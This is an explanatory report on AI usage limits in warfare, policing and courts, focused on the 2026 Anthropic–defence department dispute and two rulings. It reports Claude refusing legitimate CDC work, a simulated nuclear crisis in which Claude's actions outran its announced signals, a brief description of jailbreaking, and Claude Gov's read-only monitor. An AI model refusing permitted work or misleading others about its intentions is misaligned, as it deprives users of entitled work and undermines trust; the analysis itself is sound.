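# How AI systems' designed limits give way in warfare, policing and courts

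## What designers build in and how use can depart from it

Armies, police forces and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) for a widening range of work. Military staffs use it to sort intelligence and propose targets, police officers to compare faces and draft reports, and judges to research the law or estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Some of these systems do a single job, while others run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and can attempt almost any task described in words. The best-known American examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which ChatGPT runs on.

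AI systems used in warfare, policing and courts usually come with designed limits, which are restrictions that the maker builds into a system or attaches to it. The maker might train a model to refuse certain requests, for example, or write a ban into a contract. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a military command, a police department or a court. A deployer can depart from a designed limit in several ways, and what the maker can do about it depends largely on where the limit is, for instance in the model or in a contract.

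### The safeguard layers

A safeguard layer is any place where a limit can be set. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) separates "policy-level restrictions" on customers from "model-level safeguards". Judge Rita Lin, who heard a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, distinguished three layers: training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Workflow rules and the system's stated purpose are two more layers, and both depend mainly on the deployer.

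A language model's first limits come from training. After the model has learned from text, its maker trains it further to decline some requests, and these refusals become part of the model. The maker controls them until delivery. After that, a deployer that uses the model through the maker's servers cannot alter them, but one that holds the model's files can sometimes retrain it. The tendency to refuse is strong but can fail. Lin recorded as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Whether the maker learns of a failure depends on whether it can read the traffic, and Anthropic cannot read the traffic on the defence department's systems.

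Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers while the model runs. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns customers that its filters may block or limit some outputs, and that a block does not by itself mean a customer has broken the rules. Whoever runs the computers controls the filters. On its own service, the maker can monitor use and act on what it finds. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That total covers breaches of all the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it shows that Anthropic enforces its terms on a service it monitors, but it does not measure misuse by police or armies. Filters are much less effective on a customer's closed network. In Claude Gov, the version for US national security users, the monitoring program only records risk scores,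 which Anthropic cannot read.

The usage policy is the supplier's written terms on what customers may not do with a system. On a service it hosts, Anthropic can enforce its policy by warning a customer or by slowing, suspending or ending access. On a network the maker cannot reach, the policy is enforceable only as a contract. Lin described the policy for defence department work as "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model.

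A workflow limit governs what people do around the system. The most common is a rule that someone must approve an output before anyone acts on it. A maker can demand such a rule and design the approval screen, but the deployer decides who reviews the outputs, how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens when a reviewer objects. If the maker has access to the logs, it can see that an officer pressed "approve", but not whether the officer read the case.

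The intended purpose of a system, a term that European Union law also defines, is the use for which the maker says it designed and tested the system. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why this limit held better in older police technology. To build a tool that only matches faces, a developer has to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors. This work also produces an error rate, which the developer can break down by ethnicity or sex, and a list of uses supported by evidence. A general-purpose model is not built for one defined task. The model that drafts an email can also summarise a witness statement or sort child-protection referrals by urgency, and each new use requires only a new prompt. A police force can therefore go beyond the tested purpose without buying or installing anything, and a maker that does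 not see the prompts will not know.

A police force could confine the model to one job and test it on that job. Relins and Birks argue that every tailored product would still have the model's open-ended output, learned bias and fluent rationalisation. Their argument is convincing for written analysis, where reviewers have no agreed right answer to mark against. It is weaker for a job such as copying dates from a form, where the force can count the mistakes.

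### What the published policies forbid and allow

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says that Anthropic drew on misuse it had observed, including in weapons development and surveillance. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect eight days later, cover similar subjects with different rules.

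| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans weapons design and software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent, including through facial recognition, "battlefield management" and predictive policing | Bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" and facial recognition databases without consent |
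| Law enforcement | Bans uses that "make or suggest decisions", from opening an investigation to granting parole | Requires its own "review and approval"; bans predicting a person's offending "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling" |
| Legal decisions outside criminal justice | Requires a qualified person to review a recommended outcome, and disclosure to the person affected | Bans automating high-stakes legal actions "without human review" |
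| Government customers | May agree contracts that "tailor use restrictions" | May grant "case-by-case exceptions" |

Anthropic's rule on criminal justice is stricter than OpenAI's because it includes the word "suggest". It bars systems that recommend an arrest or a sentence, even if an officer or judge makes the final decision, and the company repeats in the same policy that human review does not make such uses permissible. OpenAI lets police and security agencies apply for approval and then requires human judgment.

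Anthropic allows "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts", but the line between research and the suggestions it forbids can be hard to apply. A list of earlier sentences for the same offence is research and a proposed sentence is a forbidden suggestion, but a summary of the evidence against three suspects, which an officer reads to choose one, falls somewhere between the two. There is a similar gap in civil cases. Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summarising from its review requirement as long as the product is not the final recommendation, so a court could comply with that wording even if the summary in effect decided the outcome.

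The exceptions for governments matter as much as the bans. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an undated help page, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what "carefully selected government entities" may do, and keeps the bans on weapons, censorship and domestic surveillance. The company says it weighs whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers and willingness to stay in dialogue, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy for defence department work went beyond intelligence analysis and also permitted offensive cyber operations.

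On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* and an accompanying set of principles. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, decisions on the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. Yet the principles also state that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they call for closer scrutiny, and that appropriate human judgment need not mean a human decision on every action a system takes. People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, such as the type of target, the duration and the area. The public ban on weapons use is thus a default, and an approved government partner may negotiate an exception. Nobody can tell from the public policies alone what a particular army or police force may do with these models, because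 that depends on contracts that outsiders may never see.

### Four different failures

Public arguments about AI going wrong often fail to distinguish four things that need different remedies. Suppose a police department buys an AI assistant that searches and summarises case records. The maker forbids using it to choose whom to arrest and requires a sergeant to approve every summary.

If the assistant invents a previous conviction, that is a failure of the model, and the remedy is better training and testing. If an officer gets the assistant to reveal something it would normally refuse to by pretending to need it for a novel, the officer has tricked the model, which is called jailbreaking. Both companies forbid this, and filters and account bans are meant to stop it.

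Suppose that the summaries are accurate and nobody tricks the system. The department could still use it outside its intended purpose, by ranking people by how often they appear in the records and sending officers to arrest those at the top of the list. Or it could keep to the intended purpose but send one sergeant 240 summaries in an eight-hour shift, without access to the original files. The sergeant would have two minutes for each summary and nothing to check it against. The department would still meet the maker's requirement that every summary be signed, but a signature would no longer mean that anyone had verified the contents.

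These failures can occur together. If the hurried sergeant misses the invented conviction, both the model and the review have failed, and a better model would fix only the first failure. But in armies, police forces and courts, the main concerns are use outside the intended purpose and required reviews that nobody properly carries out, because a maker can do everything right in training the model and still not prevent them.

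A piece of notation shows why. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a proposal for licensing AI by the use made of it, writes a deployment as

$$S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)$$

The letters in brackets stand, in order, for the model, its training and operating data, the actions open to it, the part people play, the technical controls (including shutdown) and the context of use. The licensing scheme is only a proposal, but the list is useful without it. Training determines $M$. The police department that made an arrest list changed $U$, and the one that overloaded its sergeant changed $H$, while the model stayed the same in both cases. Each request to the model was an ordinary one to summarise a record. Officers never typed the plan to arrest people, so nothing in their requests would trigger a trained refusal or a filter.

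### Decision support and the human check

Most of the systems in dispute formally provide only decision support, which means the system recommends or ranks and a person makes the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely heavily in their rules on human review, the requirement that a person check and approve an output before anyone acts on it. In the areas where Anthropic permits high-risk recommendations, it asks for a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it. OpenAI wants human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal".

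Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is the main reason why review can become merely formal. OpenAI warns in its principles that reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess what it produces, or be unable to understand it and intervene. It gives no figures for how often this happens. The admission still carries some weight because OpenAI has an interest in selling to governments, and review is the safeguard that makes such sales acceptable.

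Individual reviewers' weaknesses explain only part of this. An overworked officer may trust a ranking out of habit, but the employer sets the workload and may also treat a rejected recommendation as a delay that the officer has to justify. Relins and Birks give a reason to expect more trouble from language models than from older tools. A narrow system gives the officer a score or a possible match as a starting point for their own analysis. A language model also does the analysis and presents it in fluent prose, so the reviewer has less reason to begin an independent one.

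An agency cannot tell whether a check works by counting approvals. If reviewers accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, the system may be very accurate or the reviewers may have stopped examining them. The agency can test the reviewers by placing known errors among the real cases and counting how many they catch. More simply, it can look at how long each review took, whether the reviewer opened the original material, and whether anyone has ever stopped an action by refusing approval.

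### Who should set the limits

Departing from a maker's limit is not always wrong, because the limit itself can be mistaken. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. A restriction written for the general public led the model to refuse some requests that were part of the agency's legitimate work. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

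Governments may ask for an "any lawful use" contract term, which lets them use a system for everything the law permits. They argue that this authority should be theirs because voters can remove an elected government and courts can restrain it, while a company can rewrite its terms without asking anyone. Both suppliers concede part of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the defence department makes military decisions and private companies do not. OpenAI wants companies to help inform the most consequential choices about government AI, "not make them alone". Both firms also want government customers, so they give up little by conceding this.

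Anthropic countered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. It also told the defence department that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. A maker has real expertise on its product's reliability, and a government that overrides its judgement ought to have its own test results. The surveillance claim is partly technical, but it is mostly about how far a state may watch its citizens, and a software company has no special standing to settle that. A legislature or a court has a better claim to do so once it has taken up the question. Until then, the supplier's contract may be the most specific written limit in force.

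## Claude in the US defence department

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a set of models called Claude Gov. Anthropic made these models for national security customers and supplied them through other companies' platforms. The arrangement broke down in February 2026 over two bans in Anthropic's usage policy. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened in an order of 27 August 2026, and neither side disputed most of the facts in her account.

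### What was left of each safeguard layer

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which the commercial version may refuse to work with, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in a related case. Anthropic cannot alter, patch or shut down a Claude model after delivering it, and any change requires a new model. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it. Anthropic responds to feedback during these tests but does not run them.

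Claude Gov replaces the commercial filters with a single monitor, which records risk scores but cannot block a request or change an answer. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so it would learn of an alarming one only if someone with access to the system reported it.

The looser usage policy for defence work allowed intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans stayed in force throughout. But an analyst could still use Claude to sort intelligence about possible targets, as long as a person decided whether to strike, and the surveillance ban did not protect foreigners.

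The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to this policy. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it would have learned of an officer's banned use of Claude only from a partner company, an official or the press.

Limits on workflow and intended purpose remained only as wording in the same policy. Anthropic says the policy rules out applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", which is a statement of intended purpose. The ban on autonomous killing amounts to a workflow rule that a person must make the decision to kill. Only the department could check whether its staff followed either limit.

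The refusals that hampered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 show why a government would want a model with fewer limits. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, so a military customer will want the maker to remove such refusals in advance. But each time the maker removes a refusal, limits on the model's use depend more on the contract. Government lawyers later cited the 2025 refusals as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the health agency thought the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with how Anthropic had fixed the problem.

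The defence department accepted the two bans for more than a year. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

The department's position changed in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

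Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. He took this as a claim to an "approval role" in operational decisions. Anthropic denies asking for such a role, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both accounts may fit the same offer. Allowing exceptions would loosen the ban, but a commander who needed one would have to telephone the company during an operation.

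A second grievance concerned a question about a military operation. Press accounts link the question to the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Lin's statement of facts refers only to an "Operation Incident", in which an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a company that supplies the department with operational software. Michael described the comment as questioning the use of Claude in the operation. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, about law or morality, or about something else.

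Anthropic's question to a partner is weak evidence that it wanted a veto. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use and wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted it. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so asking a partner was one of the few ways it could learn how its model was being used.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued a memorandum on AI strategy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every departmental contract for AI services. This made the demand Anthropic had been resisting a rule for all suppliers. Amodei told the department in an email on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He also published a long essay calling for firm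 limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. The meeting ended with an ultimatum that unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage national security systems. As an alternative, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that Hegseth had treated the company as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

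Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the defence department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close", but they never signed an agreement. Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed. Lin ruled against the government in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

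### Anthropic's case for the two bans

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare because a mistake could kill US service members or civilians. When a weapon acts without a human decision, nobody can catch the model's error. The argument is about the model's current abilities, so a ban based on it should lapse if a later model proves reliable enough.

Anthropic also gave reasons that did not depend on error rates. It said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which its founders created the company. Tests cannot settle a disagreement about values, so the department had some grounds to doubt that better test results would end the dispute.

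Anthropic also claims that surveillance law has fallen behind AI. Suppose an agency lawfully holds millions of separate records of purchases, journeys and online posts. If people had to read them, the agency could investigate only a few individuals in depth. A language model could assemble a profile of each person in the records, and every step might be legal. A contract that allowed all lawful uses would then permit this profiling.

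Reliability is also a concern. Amodei told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An agency that asked a narrow question could gather material it never meant to, and the officer who asked might not notice.

### The department's objections

The department mainly argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use AI. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the department's objection to a vendor that would "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability. Amodei answered that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

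The objection is strong against a supplier that approves or rejects individual missions, but weaker against a ban that both sides know about in advance, because the department can read the terms and buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

In his memorandum of 2 March, the government's only written justification for the designation, Michael went further and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's limits. The government produced no evidence that this was possible, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide a change in a future model before delivering it. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose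 workings are opaque, but argued that the difference was whether the department could trust the company.

The veto argument is stronger when it rests on the supplier's influence over contract interpretation and new models rather than on sabotage. If an officer approves an area and a type of target, and drones then choose what to hit there, lawyers could disagree about whether a person has made the decision. An officer in doubt may have to wait for an answer, and the supplier's view will carry weight. The supplier also has leverage whenever the department wants a newer model, because it can refuse to provide one.

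But a supplier has this power mainly when the customer has no alternative. Michael came close to conceding this in September, as quoted by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said that, quite apart from the dispute, the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Buying from several suppliers deals with that problem and weakens any one company's veto, without requiring every supplier to accept all lawful uses. The universal clause instead leaves the law and the department's own rules as the only limits on use, including in areas where Anthropic says the law is out of date.

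### What simulated crises show about reliability

Anthropic based its claim about reliability on its own training and testing, and Lin's summary of the emails includes no error rates. Some independent evidence comes from experiments in which language models make decisions in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three commercial models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

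In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

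The results differed sharply between models. The counts of wins leave out the games in which a model played itself.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
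| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once. Claude never did, although it used tactical nuclear weapons more often than the other two. None of the models picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The effect of the deadlines matters most for Anthropic's argument. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it cautious. Claude's level of escalation was steadier, but its signals became less trustworthy as the stakes rose. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis reached nuclear levels, 60 to 70 per cent of its actions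 went further than it had announced.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The setup also gave one of the two powers a risk-tolerant leader, which may have encouraged aggression. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Claude Sonnet 4 is an older commercial model, not Claude Gov. People did not play the same games, so the results cannot show that human leaders would have done better.

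In an earlier experiment, which Payne summarises, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Each company's models had a consistent style, and OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when opponents exploited them. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that a model's apparently consistent style in one setting may not carry over to another.

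Together the experiments support part of Anthropic's claim. A model's behaviour in ordinary tests can be a poor guide to what it will do under pressure, which is a good reason to have a person make decisions about lethal force. But the experiments tested strategy, and an autonomous weapon also has to tell soldiers from civilians. A nuclear crisis game doesn't measure how often Claude would choose the wrong target, and an army would need that figure to decide whether the weapon was reliable enough.

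The experiments also point to a risk that the ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not cover. A general could ask Claude for advice in a crisis and then make the final decision, which the terms would allow as decision support. If the model tends to recommend escalation and the general has ten minutes to decide, its advice could affect the outcome.

### Claude's removal from defence systems

The department has since stopped using Claude, though it took about seven months. In early March its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's order. The six-month phase-out allowed this, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude posed an urgent threat.

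On 10 September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its work on classified systems to other models and would finish by the end of the month. It had moved its work on Maven, the data platform on which it had used Claude to analyse intelligence, "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and Prensa Libre published the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). According to a Korean summary of the BBC's report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the department had aimed to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems.

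The National Security Agency, part of the defence department, may be an exception. Lin cited news reports from around April that it had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. At the time, the government was discussing further work with Anthropic on Mythos while defending in court its decision to call the company a security risk.

Michael said that military users of Maven much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael led the failed negotiations and has an interest in presenting the change as an improvement. Anthropic's two bans applied only to its own models, so the change also ended their practical effect. Any supplier limits on the department's use of the replacements have to come from other contracts, including the one OpenAI announced within hours of the break with Anthropic.

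## Two court rulings on whether a supplier may set limits

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August 2026 Judge Lin held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements. In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The wording of the two laws explains some of the difference, but the judges also disagreed about how far to trust the defence department's account of the risk.

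### Why there were two designations

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that command troops or form part of a weapon. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the department's classified networks. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives federal agencies in general a similar power.

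A company contesting a designation under the 2018 law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice, according to Lawfare. The 2011 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in the federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The 2011 designation was much narrower than the boycott by military contractors that Hegseth announced in February. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the defence department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under a general licence, a contractor could even use Claude to write software for a military system. The lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the wider boycott, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

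### The two definitions compared

Both laws define a supply chain risk by listing who might do what to a system, and with what effect. Much of the wording is the same.

| Part of the definition | 2011 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
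| What they might do it to | A national security system | A "covered article", which includes software and cloud services |
| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function or use | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or use |

The government had an easier case under the 2018 law, which uses the words "any person" and "manipulate". "Any person" could be a loyal American company, and "manipulate" can be neutral, as when a physiotherapist manipulates a joint. The other law refers to an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which plainly implies hostility.

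But "manipulate" can also have a hostile sense. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it. On that reading, "otherwise manipulate" would mean to interfere as a saboteur does. The government can answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and would not have needed the word if every item already required malice.

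### Judge Lin's ruling

Most of Lin's ruling of 27 August rests on the Constitution rather than on these definitions. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation are not protected. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing how far the state should use AI, a matter of public concern.

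She relied on the officials' own words to assess their motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

Government lawyers replied that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. This is plausible, since the refusal and the publicity came at the same time. But Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had applied throughout its earlier dealings with the department, and that nobody at the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The lawyers also told her that the department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, and Anthropic's refusal to sign does not explain the designation.

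Lin also found a breach of the Fifth Amendment, which normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a danger and bars it from federal contracts. Anthropic did not learn the factual basis for the designation until it sued. A hearing might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that it could disable Claude during an operation. Lin cited the D.C. Circuit's own decision, made nine days earlier, that the government should have given Hesai, a technology company, notice and an opportunity to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

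Between declarations dated 17 and 24 March, Michael shifted the government's argument from fears of interference during an operation to fears about new versions. Lin treated this shift as one of several signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. She saw no emergency in the risk from new versions, because the department decides when to deploy them.

Lin held that Congress had aimed the 2011 law's definition at covert acts and hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not explain this. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary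 for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using the company's products. She also stressed that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and could end its contracts by lawful means.

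### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals judges had been more sympathetic to the department from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's summary of their order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The D.C. Circuit (2026) also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

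At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September they outvoted Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

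The majority relied on dictionary definitions of the key words. To "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, quotes these passages.

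The rest of the argument does not depend on motive. Anthropic controls Claude's design and does not allow two uses. If it enforces those limits through the model's behaviour, the department loses a function it may need in a war. Because Anthropic trains each replacement model, it has some control for as long as the department wants newer versions.

Katsas warned of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, Reuters reported. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that a model can block legitimate work. But any model trained to refuse some requests carries that risk, and Anthropic's two bans were only contract terms. The risk of a sudden refusal is a good reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly, but a weaker reason to exclude one supplier, unless the department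 has evidence that that supplier would secretly add refusals.

The majority also gave the department "more deference" on "assessments of national security", and it rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. The different definitions cannot explain the conflict with Lin over retaliation, because the same First Amendment applied in both courts. The courts may have disagreed because they were reviewing different actions. Lin considered the designation under the 2011 law together with the public orders in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's views, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the 2018 law.

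Supreme Court precedent leaves room for both approaches. A commentary on the legal site Just Security contrasts *Hawaii*, a case about national security and foreign affairs, with *Department of Commerce*, an administrative law case that Lin relied on when she held that agencies must give genuine reasons. The justices did not say in either case what a court should do when an agency invokes national security but the record suggests a pretext. According to the commentary, courts should defer to a military judgement that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but not to the use of a security label as a punishment.

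### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition in the 2018 law. She concluded from its wording and legislative history that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the department about its restrictions openly and in advance, so on her reading it was not a supply chain risk.

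She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" a product if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Suppose a company licenses mapping software for 500 users, and the program blocks the 501st. The company has controlled how its product works and declined to allow a use, which fits the majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny". A secretary is unlikely to call this a threat to national security, but the definition would no longer prevent one from doing so.

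The majority's approach has some merit, because a system that refuses a soldier's order can do the same damage in battle whether or not the contract mentions the restriction. But disclosure helps the department before the battle, because officials who know about a restriction can test for it, plan around it or choose another product. This is a strong reason to reserve the label for deception.

### Can refusing a contract term be a security risk?

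Both rulings leave the government free to decline a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. They conflict over whether a supplier's refusal to accept "any lawful use" can itself make it a security risk. Being designated costs a company far more than losing one customer. Anthropic estimated that the designation and the business restrictions together would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Government lawyers pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave those reports little weight because she had suspended the measures in March.

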